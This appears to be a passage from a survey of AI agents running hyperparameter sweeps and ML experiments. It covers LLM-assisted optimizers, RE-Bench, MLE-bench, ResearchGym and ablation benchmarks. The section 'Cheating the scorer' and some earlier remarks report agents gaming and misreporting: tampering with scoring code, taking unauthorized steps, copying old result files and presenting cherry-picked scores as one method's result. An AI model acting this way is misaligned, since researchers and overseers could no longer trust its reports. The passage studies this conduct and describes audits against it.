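A search that starts from a good default already draws on human knowledge. In *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a language model's apparent advantage comes from that default. The task was to choose among four types of classifier and set their hyperparameters on eight tabular datasets, with five seeds each. Claude Haiku, the language model, received the dataset's description, the best setting so far and the search history, and proposed one setting at a time.

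After a single evaluation, the language-model method averaged 88.7 per cent validation accuracy, compared with 83.7 for random search and 86.7 for TPE. This lead came from a fixed default setting, a random forest with 100 trees, which the software evaluated before it called any model. Earlier work had credited such early leads to the language model's prior knowledge. Over the next eleven evaluations, proposals from the language model, Haiku, added 0.40 percentage points of validation accuracy and nothing measurable on test data.

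Rodrigues and colleagues then had random search try the same default first. The language model led by 0.20 points after two evaluations, but its lead was gone after five, and random search was 0.37 points ahead after twelve. They recommend starting a classical search from a sensible default, without a language model.

That advice fits Haiku better than it fits the strongest models tested. In a second experiment with seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max averaged 89.9 per cent validation accuracy after twelve proposals, while random search starting from the default settings reached about 89.5 after twelve evaluations. Most of the difference between the models came from one dataset, where the task is to identify a vehicle's type from measurements of its silhouette. The default settings scored 73.5 per cent on its test data, while classical search, Sonnet and Qwen3.7-max all found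 settings that scored about 82. The other five models stayed between 73 and 75 per cent, and Haiku was still stuck after 40 evaluations. The confined agent failed in the same way, but some models avoid this failure, at least on this dataset.

In *AgentTTS*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that an agent searched more efficiently than traditional optimizers on the related problem of dividing a fixed amount of compute among the stages of a complex task. The agent started with rules drawn from pilot experiments on such tasks, including that some stages need a large model while others do better with many attempts by a small one. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of those rules and the agent's skill at using them, much as the early lead in the tabular study reflected both the model and its default.

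### Searches of only five runs

Many real sweeps are short because each run takes a lot of compute. Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHPOBench*, built 30 tasks from the code of recent machine-learning projects and allowed five runs after an initial baseline, each with about a tenth of the original training budget. A score of 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and 1 means matching the project's published result. They tested 12 language models against random search, TPE and a variant of BOHB without its early stopping.

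The ranking depends on which of the five runs counts:

| Method | Score of the fifth run | Score of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 0.469 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 0.347 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 | 0.195 |
| BOHB variant | 0.018 | 0.291 |
| Random search | −0.034 | 0.325 |
| TPE | −0.113 | 0.298 |

Huai and colleagues use the fifth run for their main results because, they argue, a good experimenter keeps and refines earlier gains. This puts classical optimizers at a disadvantage. Random search is no more likely to find its best setting on the last run than on any other, so anyone using it would take the best of the five. By that measure, random search beat all six of the smaller open-weight models that the team ran itself, and it was statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.5. Sonnet still had a substantial lead over random search.

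Five runs are also too few for TPE to learn much. This version sampled at random until it had at least two results, and then had only a handful to divide into better and worse groups. The agents could read the task description and training logs, which the optimizers did not receive. So the benchmark shows that a strong language model with more information can choose better than near-random sampling when runs are scarce, but it provides little evidence about longer searches.

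The agents used the results of their runs. When Huai and colleagues hid the results of the five runs from Qwen3-32B, its score fell from 0.148 to 0.052. The agents also searched in very different ways. On a task that classifies research papers from their citations, the baseline accuracy was 83.5 per cent. Sonnet's first change lowered it to 82.2. The agent then went back, changed fewer things at once and reached 85.2, where it stayed. Llama-3.1-8B reached 85.0 on its first attempt but finished on 81.0, and Gemma2-2B ran the baseline five times.

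### An agent that can consult an optimizer

Brunzema and colleagues gave an agent more control than Centaur does, along with better tools. Their agent, Sara, chooses every run and can first query lenz, a program that fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. This statistical model predicts the score of an untried setting and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Without using up a training run, Sara can ask lenz for a candidate, request predictions for settings it proposes itself, narrow the search space or change the rule for picking candidates.

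The study compared Sara with Ax, a well-tuned Bayesian optimization package, and with LLAMBO, Centaur and evenly spread sampling. Each method ran with ten seeds and the same number of evaluations, and the language-model methods normally used Claude Opus 4.8. The hyperparameter tests came from LCBench, which estimates the accuracy of a small neural network from recorded training runs. Each search could try 80 combinations of values for seven hyperparameters. The table gives the median gap to the best known accuracy in percentage points, so lower is better.

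| Method | Airlines | Covertype | Dionis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread sampling | 2.29 | 10.40 | 12.52 |
| Ax | 1.30 | 3.63 | 3.01 |
| LLAMBO | 1.21 | 3.38 | 4.95 |
| Centaur | 2.78 | 9.36 | 15.57 |
| Sara, Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.21 | 3.50 | 2.60 |
| Sara, GPT 5.5 | 1.00 | 3.41 | 2.42 |

Sara did slightly better than Ax on all three datasets. Some of that advantage comes from a text description of the network and of what each hyperparameter does, which the language-model methods received and Ax cannot use. The description mainly improved the early runs. Without it, Sara converged at about the same rate as Ax.

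The benefit was larger where the text contained more information about the answer. On four simulated chemical reactions, with 40 evaluations each, the language model could infer from the reaction's name roughly which temperature and solvent to try. LLAMBO and Sara both started well, but LLAMBO then stalled far from the best yield. Sara used the statistical model to refine the conditions and finished closer to the best yield than Ax on all four reactions.

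Brunzema and colleagues tested what lenz contributes by hiding its predictions and proposals from the agent, leaving it with an ordinary command line. The agent did clearly worse without lenz on artificial functions with 12 and 16 inputs, which were generated at random so that no model could have seen them in training. On standard test functions, some searches without lenz suddenly sped up because the language model had recognized the function, even though Brunzema and colleagues had renamed its inputs and moved its optimum. A language model's success on a famous benchmark may therefore come partly from recall.

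Centaur did worse than Sara on all eleven tasks where both ran, and worse than evenly spread sampling on two of the LCBench datasets. But these searches had only 40 to 200 evaluations, the first ten of which Centaur leaves to CMA-ES alone, while Ferreira and colleagues' searches averaged over 330. CMA-ES needs many runs, so Centaur may have had enough evaluations to start working in their study but not in this one.

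How much Sara controlled the search also depended on the prompt. In early trials, Sara sometimes accepted whatever lenz proposed, which reduced the system to standard Bayesian optimization. Brunzema and colleagues had to instruct Sara to treat the decisions as its own and to state what it expected to learn before each run. Even then, it sometimes requested settings in batches to save turns.

### Gains from outside the search space

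All the optimizers above, and Sara, need someone to define the hyperparameters first, but an agent that edits code does not. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this freedom helps by running Claude Opus 4.6 on six scientific benchmarks under two conditions. In one, the agent could change anything in the training code, and in the other it could only launch random search or TPE over the existing hyperparameters. Each run had 12 hours and eight GPUs.

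| Benchmark | Gain with free code editing | Gain from tuning alone | Earlier tuning of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomical events) | 0.5% | 0.2% | Tuned on validation data |
| DART-Eval (DNA activity) | 6.1% | 2.7% | None reported |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | 7.5% | 3.5% | None reported |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | 11.6% | 1.4% | Hyperparameter search |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | 45.9% | 4.3% | Hyperparameter search |
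| PFDelta (power grids) | 47.9% | 4.6% | Hyperparameter search |

Gains are relative to the published baseline, and those for free editing are averages of four runs. Tuning alone recovered almost half of the agent's gain from changing the code on two benchmarks, and about a tenth on the last three. This share closely follows the final column, and was small where the original researchers had already searched the hyperparameters. On Mars-Bench, the agent replaced the object-detection model with a better one. On PFDelta, it rewrote the loss to be much closer to the benchmark's own error measure. It made the PFDelta change less reliably, in only two of the four runs. Those two gained about 65 per cent, and the other two about 30 per cent.

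This seems to conflict with Ferreira and colleagues, whose code-editing agent with the same model only tied with TPE. The difference between the tasks probably explains the discrepancy. Karpathy's script was a compact, modern design in which 14 well-chosen hyperparameters, including the model's depth and width, already covered much of what was worth changing. On a scientific benchmark that still uses an old detector, an agent can gain much more by changing the detector itself, which a search over its learning rate cannot do.

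### Who should choose the next run

When the set of hyperparameters is fixed and the budget allows dozens of runs, a language model that only reads a list of past results is an unreliable choice. LLAMBO with Claude Opus 4.8 performed about as well as Ax on two LCBench datasets, but did worse on the third and on every test function and chemical reaction. The confined agent and most of the models on the vehicle dataset hardly explored. Ferreira and colleagues, Rodrigues and colleagues, and Brunzema and colleagues all conclude that a classical algorithm should keep the numerical record and use it to propose settings.

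The studies disagree about whether the language model or the classical algorithm should make the final choice. In Centaur, CMA-ES chooses most runs and the language model overrides a minority. Sara makes every choice and treats the algorithm's proposal as advice. The direct comparison favours Sara, but only in short searches and with a stronger model than most of those in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments. Rodrigues and colleagues would leave the language model out, but their evidence comes mainly from a small model and easy datasets. Huai and colleagues' results favour letting a strong model choose when only five runs are available, because a classical algorithm then has almost nothing to learn from.

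Both hybrids are also limited to a search space that people define, whereas the largest gains that Zhong and colleagues recorded came from changing the model or the loss. Ferreira and colleagues suggest pairing CMA-ES with an agent that edits code, which could add or remove hyperparameters while CMA-ES sets their values. Such a system would have to determine when a code change makes earlier scores obsolete, since a learning rate that failed with the old architecture may work well with the new one.

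## RE-Bench and MLE-bench

In the comparisons with classical optimizers, agents mostly had to improve one metric of an existing model. RE-Bench and MLE-bench use broader machine-learning tasks, in which tuning is only part of the work, and compare agents with people. RE-Bench has seven research-engineering tasks that human experts also attempted. MLE-bench has 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate predictive model. In both benchmarks, agents are told how success will be measured, and the grade depends on the final product, not the experiments behind it.

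### RE-Bench's tasks and scores

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, released RE-Bench in November 2024. Each of its seven tasks gives the agent a machine, a goal and a measure to improve. In two tasks scored on speed, the agent speeds up a fine-tuning script or writes faster GPU code for computing running totals. In two scored on loss, where lower is better, the agent repairs a damaged language model or builds a model without some standard mathematical operations. In the other three, the agent trains a small model to answer questions better, writes a program that helps a language model solve coding problems, or predicts the best hyperparameters for a training run too large to try.

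To set a human baseline for RE-Bench, METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. Wijk and colleagues (2024) reported in *RE-Bench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, that 82 per cent of these attempts made some progress and 24 per cent matched or beat a strong reference solution.

Because the tasks use different units, RE-Bench converts each result to a normalized score:

normalized score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

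The starting solution scores 0, the reference solution scores 1, and an attempt that beats the reference scores above 1. In the running-totals task, the starting code takes 4.76 milliseconds and the reference code takes 1.6, according to the benchmark's documentation as catalogued by Ecosyste.ms. The task uses the logarithm of the time, so the two results are 1.56 and 0.47. Code that takes 2.4 milliseconds has a result of 0.88 and a normalized score of (1.56 − 0.88) / (1.56 − 0.47), or about 0.62.

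### A sweep that must predict a larger run

The scaling-law task is the closest to a routine sweep. The agent chooses a model's hidden size (the width of its layers) and number of training steps. The final run may use 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, but the agent's own experiments may use at most 10¹⁶ each, so it has to predict the best settings for a run 50 times larger than any it can try.

With a fixed amount of compute, a wider model gets fewer training steps. If the model is too narrow, it cannot learn enough from the data, and if it is too wide, training ends too soon. An agent could approach the task like this:

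1. Choose several small compute budgets, such as 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations.
2. At each budget, train models of different widths for as many steps as the budget allows.
3. Record the width with the lowest loss at each budget.
4. Fit a trend to those widths and another to the losses, and extend both to 5 × 10¹⁷.
5. Submit the width, the number of steps and the predicted loss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best width is 160 at one compute budget and 256 at a budget ten times larger. The best width grows by a factor of 1.6 for every tenfold increase in compute. A 50-fold increase from the larger budget is about 1.7 tenfold steps, so the predicted width is 256 × 1.6^1.7, or about 570. If an unlucky seed makes 320 look best at the larger budget, the growth factor becomes 2 and the prediction becomes 320 × 2^1.7, or about 1,040. A 25 per cent error in one small sweep therefore leads to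 an error of more than 80 per cent in the final choice. More budgets and more seeds would make the trend less sensitive to such errors.

The scorer estimates the loss of the submitted setting from a sweep METR ran beforehand, then adds the error in the agent's predicted loss. An agent that picks a good width but badly misjudges the loss therefore loses points, so the score depends partly on inference as well as search. However, because the scorer receives only the submitted numbers, an agent that relied on a published scaling law and hardly ran the sweep could score as well as one that ran it carefully.

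### People and agents at different budgets

The first results depended heavily on the time allowed. Wijk and colleagues found that with two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. A time budget could cover several attempts, such as sixteen half-hour attempts in eight hours, and only the best counted. Agents tried ideas much faster than people did, and one wrote faster GPU code than any of the experts, but agents gained less from extra time.

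METR (2026) later turned this crossing point into a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress. The budget includes the cost of experiments as well as labour or running the model. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible. It estimated that a 1 per cent speed-up costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, based on interviews with two frequent contributors and a language model's estimates of past work.

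Six agent runs started from a record of 85.56 seconds. METR estimated that, after more than $10,000 of spending, their expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,000. A horizon of $3,000 means the agent achieved what $3,000 of human work would buy, in this case a speed-up of about 1.2 per cent, or one second. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better setup would reduce the cost of these gains but not make them much larger.

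The agents' own records of progress were too optimistic. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to improve the code steadily, but when METR timed their final versions again, they were no faster than the starting code, because both models had selected runs that were fast by chance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR judged that the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70 per cent of the changes. On code that people had already optimized heavily, human work was still better value for money at large budgets.

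### What 0.9744 on RE-Bench means

Claude Opus 4.6 has a score of 0.9744 in Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* results table. The lab calculated this by averaging pass-or-fail results from METR's logs, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The figure is consistent with 38 passes in 39 runs. It is not a normalized score, which at 0.9744 would mean that the model almost matched the reference solutions.

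| Model | Average of pass-or-fail results |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.35 |
| o3 | 0.19 |
| o1-preview | 0.01 |

The lab does not state the pass mark. According to METR, pass marks on such benchmarks depend on how long people take, on average, to reach a given score. The table is good evidence that Opus 4.6 passes far more reliably than earlier models, but it does not show how far its solutions exceeded the pass mark. Thirty-nine runs across seven tasks is an average of fewer than six per task, which is little evidence about the scaling-law task in particular. With a pass rate this close to 1, the test can measure almost no further improvement in newer models.

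### MLE-bench's competitions and medals

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) turned Kaggle competitions into an automatic test in *MLE-bench*. They started from 5,673 completed competitions, excluded those run by the community, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. They rated 22 as low complexity, meaning that an experienced engineer could write a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting training time. They rated another 38 as medium and 15 as high.

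The agent receives a description and a dataset and has to submit a file of predictions. Kaggle often keeps its test answers private, so the team usually held back part of the public training data as a new test set. They then compared each submission with the competition's final human ranking and awarded medals by Kaggle's rules:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
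| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% |

MLE-bench's main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. A bronze requires finishing in the top 40 per cent of a small competition but the top 10 per cent of a large one, so some bronzes are much easier to win than others. Agents also had newer methods than many of the original competitors, so a medal does not show that an agent would have beaten those people if they had used today's tools.

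Most MLE-bench solutions involve a sweep, though no task is purely one. An agent has to choose a type of model, prepare the data, and try different learning rates, model sizes and training times. It can check the format of its submission file as often as it likes, but the check does not return a score, so the agent must hold out some of its training data and build its own validation test. Most of the tuning experiments in the previous section provided one.

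### From 17 per cent to harder competitions

In the first experiments, each agent had 24 hours and one GPU per competition. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, winning medals in 16.9 per cent of attempts with AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle. A scaffold is the software around a language model that supplies its prompts and tools and controls when it runs.

The scaffold mattered about as much as the model. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7 per cent of attempts with AIDE, 4.4 per cent with OpenHands and 0.8 per cent with MLAB. OpenHands and MLAB, which are general-purpose scaffolds, often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its solution. All three let the model run commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk, and the agents rarely accounted for how long their code would take to run.

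On MLE-bench, extra attempts helped agents much more than extra time. With eight attempts at each competition, o1-preview won a medal in 34.1 per cent of them, about twice its single-attempt rate. Extending GPT-4o's time from 24 to 100 hours raised its rate only from 8.7 to 11.8 per cent. A second GPU made no clear difference, and in the logs that Chan and colleagues checked, the agent never tried to use it. The eight-attempt rate counts a competition as a success if any attempt won a medal, but an agent without the test answers cannot tell which attempt that was.

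Scores rose quickly after 2024. *MARS* (February 2026) lists results on the 15 high-complexity competitions, where ML-Master 2.0, built on a DeepSeek model, won medals in 42.2 per cent of attempts. The scaffold still made a large difference. Gemini 3 Pro won medals in 40.0 per cent of attempts with the Leeroo scaffold and 17.8 per cent with AIDE, although the two tests used different computing environments. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) also reports large differences between scaffolds with the same model. A medal rate therefore describes a combination of model, scaffold and machine. Stronger models have appeared since these tests.

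### Search strategy and the choice of a final solution

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) separates two parts of a scaffold. The search policy selects which earlier solution to work on next. The operators are the prompts for each kind of step, such as writing a first draft, fixing an error or making an improvement. AIDE's policy is greedy, so it always selects the solution with the best validation score. Its improvement operator is a prompt to make exactly one measurable change at a time, as in a careful ablation.

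The team tested two less greedy policies on MLE-bench Lite, the benchmark's 22 low-complexity competitions. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) sometimes returns to weaker solutions that it has explored less. Evolutionary search keeps a group of solutions and combines or modifies them. With AIDE's operators, neither policy clearly outperformed the greedy one.

Better operators raised the medal rate from 39.8 to 45.5 per cent with the DeepSeek R1 model and a greedy policy. The new operators varied how complex a solution the model should attempt, encouraged it to reason at length, and showed it only the relevant part of the record. Switching from the greedy policy to MCTS added only about two percentage points more. The computing environment also affected the results. AIDE with o1-preview had scored 35.2 per cent on these competitions in the original tests, but scored 45.9 per cent in the new software.

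All these agents guided their search by cross-validation. They divided the training data into five parts, trained five times, holding out a different part each time, and averaged the five scores. Over 24 hours, AIDE's validation results kept improving while its medal rate on the test data levelled off and fell slightly.

To measure the effect of choosing final solutions by validation score, Toledo and colleagues let each agent search as usual but picked its final solution by test score. The medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, because the agents had already found better solutions than the ones they submitted. For MCTS and evolutionary search, this change helped as much as using test scores throughout the search, while the greedy agents got more than 60 per cent of that gain.

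In the experiment, taking the best test result among the top three solutions by validation score raised the medal rate by about 10 points. *AIRA_2* (2026) attributes the gap to repeated use of the same validation data and to agents gaming their self-reported scores, and adds that random variation between runs can also misdirect a search. A real project can't select by test score, but an agent can keep several candidates and compare them on fresh data at the end.

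### Does broader exploration help?

A greedy agent may spend a whole search refining one idea. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2025) concluded that agents do better when they explore more widely. The researchers tested three agents on eight research problems, such as protecting private training data and learning from few examples. They measured diversity by converting each version of the code into a list of numbers and calculating how far the versions lay from their average. The AI Scientist, which tries many ideas in parallel, achieved the best results overall. Claude Code, which refined one line of work, had the lowest diversity and mostly did worse.

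That comparison had several weaknesses. The agents used different language models and code editors. Claude Code completed only 7 per cent of its planned steps on average, so its low diversity may be partly because it stopped early. Zou and colleagues also reported the best test result from three rounds, which favours an agent whose results vary widely.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger version of the benchmark, in which six agents used the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor. Each agent attempted 18 tasks three times, with 100 experiments per attempt. The benchmark selected the final solution by validation score and then tested it once. Under these conditions, the earlier measure of diversity had a correlation of 0.09 with the final result, which could easily be due to chance. The number of distinct kinds of solution tried had a correlation of 0.01.

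The simplest agent followed the keep-or-discard rule of Karpathy's autoresearch. Its average improvement was 0.192 on a scale where 1 is the full range of the measure. The second version of the AI Scientist, which uses an elaborate tree search, scored 0.193. Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search works well when many small changes help, and that broader search is worthwhile when most changes fail. They built an agent that starts greedily and broadens its search once progress stops, and it scored 0.208. The result is encouraging but weak support for their explanation, because they designed the agent after studying the same 18 tasks they tested it on.

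Agents that found their first improvement sooner also tended to finish with higher scores. Some of this correlation probably comes from differences in task difficulty. On an easy task, almost any agent improves early and ends with a large gain, so pooling all the tasks can make an early start look more useful than it is.

### Occasional success in ResearchGym

Average scores can hide how often an agent fails completely. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tests agents on the code of five research papers from 2025, with each paper's new method removed. The agents must try to beat the remaining baselines. An agent based on GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It beat the strongest baseline in one of 15 attempts and completed 26.5 per cent of the sub-tasks on average.

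In the successful attempt, the agent worked on methods for explaining predictions that a model makes from time-series data. On one version of the paper's main measure, the agent scored 0.589, compared with 0.463 for the published method, which the researchers had withheld. On the other version it scored 0.525, below both the published method (0.602) and the baseline (0.573). Garikaparthi and colleagues count this as beating the published result because they average the measures. The agent found a competitive method, but a researcher who cared about the second version would have kept the baseline.

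The agent still failed to beat the baselines when Garikaparthi and colleagues told it the central idea of each withheld method, so lack of ideas was not the main obstacle. In one attempt, it correctly described a system that would generate extra training data for a robot-control task. But training continued even though the store of generated data was empty at every checkpoint, so the agent was not running the experiment it had planned. The final score was 71, against 4,101 for the published method.

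Several other failures are directly relevant to sweeps. Agents often changed several things at once or altered the evaluation between runs, so they could not tell which change had helped. In one attempt, Claude Code monitored a crashed training job for eight hours. It noticed the log had stopped changing but assumed the computer was delaying the output.

The GPT-5 agent scored lower when it had a tool for launching parallel jobs, although running experiments in parallel should suit a sweep. It averaged 0.13 of the published methods' scores with the tool, compared with 0.39 in the ordinary attempts. On the robot-control task, it started three jobs, mistook their empty logs for a sign of failure and cancelled them all after 52 minutes.

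The models in this study date from 2025, and Opus 4.6's pass rate on RE-Bench suggests that later ones are more reliable on well-defined tasks. ResearchGym's tasks are also harder than a routine sweep because the agent has to invent a method. But the agent also failed to monitor jobs and keep comparisons fair, and those failures do not depend on how original the method is.

### Cheating the scorer

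Agents can also score well through reward hacking, which means exploiting a weakness in the scorer instead of doing the task. In 2025, METR reported that recent models had done this in RE-Bench attempts, for example by interfering with the code that measured their results. The optimizers in earlier sections could exploit a faulty scorer only by finding settings that triggered the fault, but an agent that can read and edit files may deliberately look for a fault or create one.

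The problem continued in later models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes agents that completed projects that would take experts days or weeks, especially where progress was easy to check. But METR found cheating in several apparently successful runs on long tasks. When tasks were hard, agents routinely took deceptive or unauthorized steps to finish them or to appear to have finished.

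An agent may cheat by reporting results selectively, without changing the scorer. In ResearchGym, Claude Code tested two configurations of a system that matches images with text. One found the right text for an image 79.0 per cent of the time, but the right image for a text only 0.1 per cent of the time. The other scored 0.1 and 79.3 per cent on the same two tasks. The agent reported the two high scores as results of a single method. Both scores came from real runs, but neither configuration had achieved both, and Garikaparthi and colleagues rejected the result. In an early trial, the agent also copied result files left by previous runs, and the researchers then isolated the workspaces.

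Benchmark designers have responded with separate audits. Chan and colleagues used a language model to search agents' logs for broken rules and a plagiarism detector to compare their code with public Kaggle solutions. They found no violations in 2024, but agents were much weaker then. Garikaparthi and colleagues had another agent inspect the logs and file changes after each attempt, and tested this agent by planting known cheats.

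### How far a high score carries over to a sweep

If an audit rules out cheating, a high score on either benchmark is good evidence that an agent can write training code, recover from crashes and find better settings within a budget, which is much of the work in a sweep. The score is strongest as evidence of how well the agent searches once someone has chosen a sound metric. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that MLE-bench's competitions come with clean data, a clear problem and a clear metric, while in real research people often have to work these out.

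RE-Bench and MLE-bench grade only the best solution or the final submission, but a researcher who orders a sweep usually wants all the results, including those from settings that did badly. If the plan calls for five learning rates with three seeds each, an agent could skip six of the fifteen runs, change the batch size halfway through and still find a model good enough for a gold medal on MLE-bench. Its results would not show how the loss depends on the learning rate.

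The mismatch is greater for an ablation, where the correct finding may be that a component makes no difference. That finding can save other researchers time, but it doesn't improve the model, so it adds nothing to the score on a benchmark that rewards improvement. An agent trained or selected for high scores therefore has no incentive to test for it carefully, with enough seeds and separate tuning for each version.

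## Tests of planning ablations and completing experiments

Some benchmarks grade an experiment's plan, code, run and conclusion instead of its final score. On these tests, language models plan ablations moderately well, but agents from early 2025 almost never got every part of an experiment right.

### Planning an ablation

*AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tests planning without running any experiments. In its AuthorAblation task, a language model reads a machine-learning paper up to the end of the method section and proposes up to five ablations. The answer key for each of the 83 papers is the list of ablations the paper reports. In ReviewerAblation, the model reads a complete submission to the ICLR conference and proposes up to two missing ablations. The answer key for these 350 submissions comes from the official reviews.

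Recall (*R*) is the share of the key's ablations that the model proposed, and precision (*P*) is the share of the model's proposals that match the key. The F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is high only when both are high.

Language models also do the marking. For AuthorAblation, two ablations match only if they target the same component and make a compatible change. If the authors replaced the component, at least one of the proposed replacements must be the same, and a proposal simply to remove it doesn't count. Three models compare each plan with the key and decide by majority vote. Neither list is labelled as the key, and each model gets the ablations in a different order, because models can favour their own answers or whatever comes first.

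Abramovich and Chechik compared the judges' vote with human labels and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is only moderate, so a small difference between two models could come from the judges.

### One task in detail

Image Processing GNN, a 2024 method for sharpening low-resolution images, treats an image as a network of linked points. It gives detailed areas more links, uses single pixels rather than square patches as points, and links each pixel to both nearby and distant parts of the image. The paper reports four ablations, which the table compares with the ideas two models listed in their reasoning.

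| Authors' ablation | Qwen 3.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Give every point the same number of links | Match | Match |
| Use patches instead of pixels | Match | Match |
| Remove the nearby links | Match: use one range of links instead of both | Match |
| Remove the distant links | Match: same proposal | Missing |

Qwen proposed comparing one range with both, which covers two of the authors' ablations. The rules allow this, so its recall on this list is 4/4. Its precision is 3/5 because its other two proposals, testing the measure of detail and the encoding of relative position, match none of the authors' ablations. Its F1 is 0.75. Llama also made three matching proposals out of five, but its recall is 3/4, so its F1 is 0.67.

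Abramovich and Chechik consider the extra proposals relevant, but these proposals still lower precision. The median paper has three ablations in its key, so a model that always makes five proposals will often have a precision of at most 60 per cent, unless several proposals match the same entry.

### Results on AblationBench

In the version of *AblationBench* that ICML listed in 2026, the best system, GPT-5.4 with a single prompt, identified 45 per cent of the ablations on average across the two tasks.

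| Model | AuthorAblation recall | AuthorAblation precision | ReviewerAblation recall | ReviewerAblation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| o3-mini | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

An agent that could inspect files and revise its plan did no better than the single prompt. With GPT-5.4 the overall F1 was 0.35 either way, and with three of the other four models the agent did worse.

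Doctoral students in machine learning planned ablations better than GPT-5.4, with an average F1 of 0.66 compared with 0.43. Each student spent about an hour on one AuthorAblation paper. Their precision was 1.82 times that of GPT-5.4, partly because they were more selective. But the human average covers only ten students, because Abramovich and Chechik excluded another five who had misunderstood the task or the paper. This makes the human score higher than a typical volunteer's.

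The models were much better at proposing to remove a component than at proposing a useful replacement, although replacements and other modifications make up 59 per cent of the AuthorAblation key. The modifications they did suggest were often hyperparameter changes. An agent that does this may sweep minor settings when the research question calls for an ablation of the main idea.

### Good ablations missing from the answer key

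A 2021 paper in AuthorAblation is about predicting numbers when some values are rare in the training data. It introduced two techniques, one to smooth the distribution of the target values and the other to smooth the model's internal features. An obvious ablation is to use each technique without the other. Qwen proposed this but got no credit, because the answer key lists only changes to the details of the smoothing, the loss function and the data.

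Annotators recorded only the experiments that authors had labelled as ablations, so the same comparison under another name would not count. Their instructions also excluded hyperparameter tuning, yet the answer key for the 2021 paper includes the smoothing width. Authors also have a reason to leave out an ablation that would make their method look unnecessary, and a model that proposes it would lose precision.

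To estimate the size of the problem, Abramovich and Chechik examined 105 proposals by GPT-5.4 for the 21 papers they had set aside for development. Of these, 58 matched the key and another seven were valuable but unlisted. Giving credit for those seven would raise precision from 55 to 62 per cent, so most of the unmatched proposals failed for other reasons. The estimate depends on their own judgement of what is valuable, and GPT-5.4 was more precise on these papers than on the test papers, where its precision was 35 per cent. A stronger model may also have more good ideas that are missing from the key.

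Reviewers' suggestions are an independent and fairly good source of answers. For 41 of 50 development papers, the authors accepted the suggested ablations and added them in their reply or a later revision. But reviewers sometimes miss sensible ablations. One submission used two changes to improve a method for detecting whether an example was in a model's training data. Llama proposed testing each change alone to find out which one helped, but no reviewer had asked for this.

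### Rating the quality of a plan

Experts can instead judge each plan on its merits. *AbGen* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,000 expert-annotated examples from 677 papers on language processing. Each example gives the research context and names one module or process, and the language model writes a detailed design for ablating it. This task is easier than AuthorAblation in one respect, because the model doesn't have to decide which component matters.

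The ratings cover importance, faithfulness and soundness, which roughly mean that the ablation is worth running, fits the research it is meant to test, and would work as an experiment. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 fell well short of human experts on all three. In another version of the benchmark, with 1,500 examples from 807 papers, Zhao and colleagues also found a significant gap for newer models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and o4-mini, both from the first half of 2025.

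Zhao and colleagues also tried to automate the ratings, but the automatic scores differed significantly from human ones. They then built a second benchmark, AbGen-Eval, to measure how reliable automatic scoring is. It seems to work better when the judge only compares a plan with a list, as in AblationBench, though a good idea that isn't on the list gets no credit.

*AblateCell*, a paper on models of biological cells, uses an expert consensus as its standard. Three computational biologists and three doctoral students in machine learning also took the test. They independently reproduced the methods and designed ablations, with two hours per task, and the study compared their results with the consensus. A consensus should depend less on one team's preferences than a list copied from a paper does, but it takes more work to produce.

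### Filling in missing code

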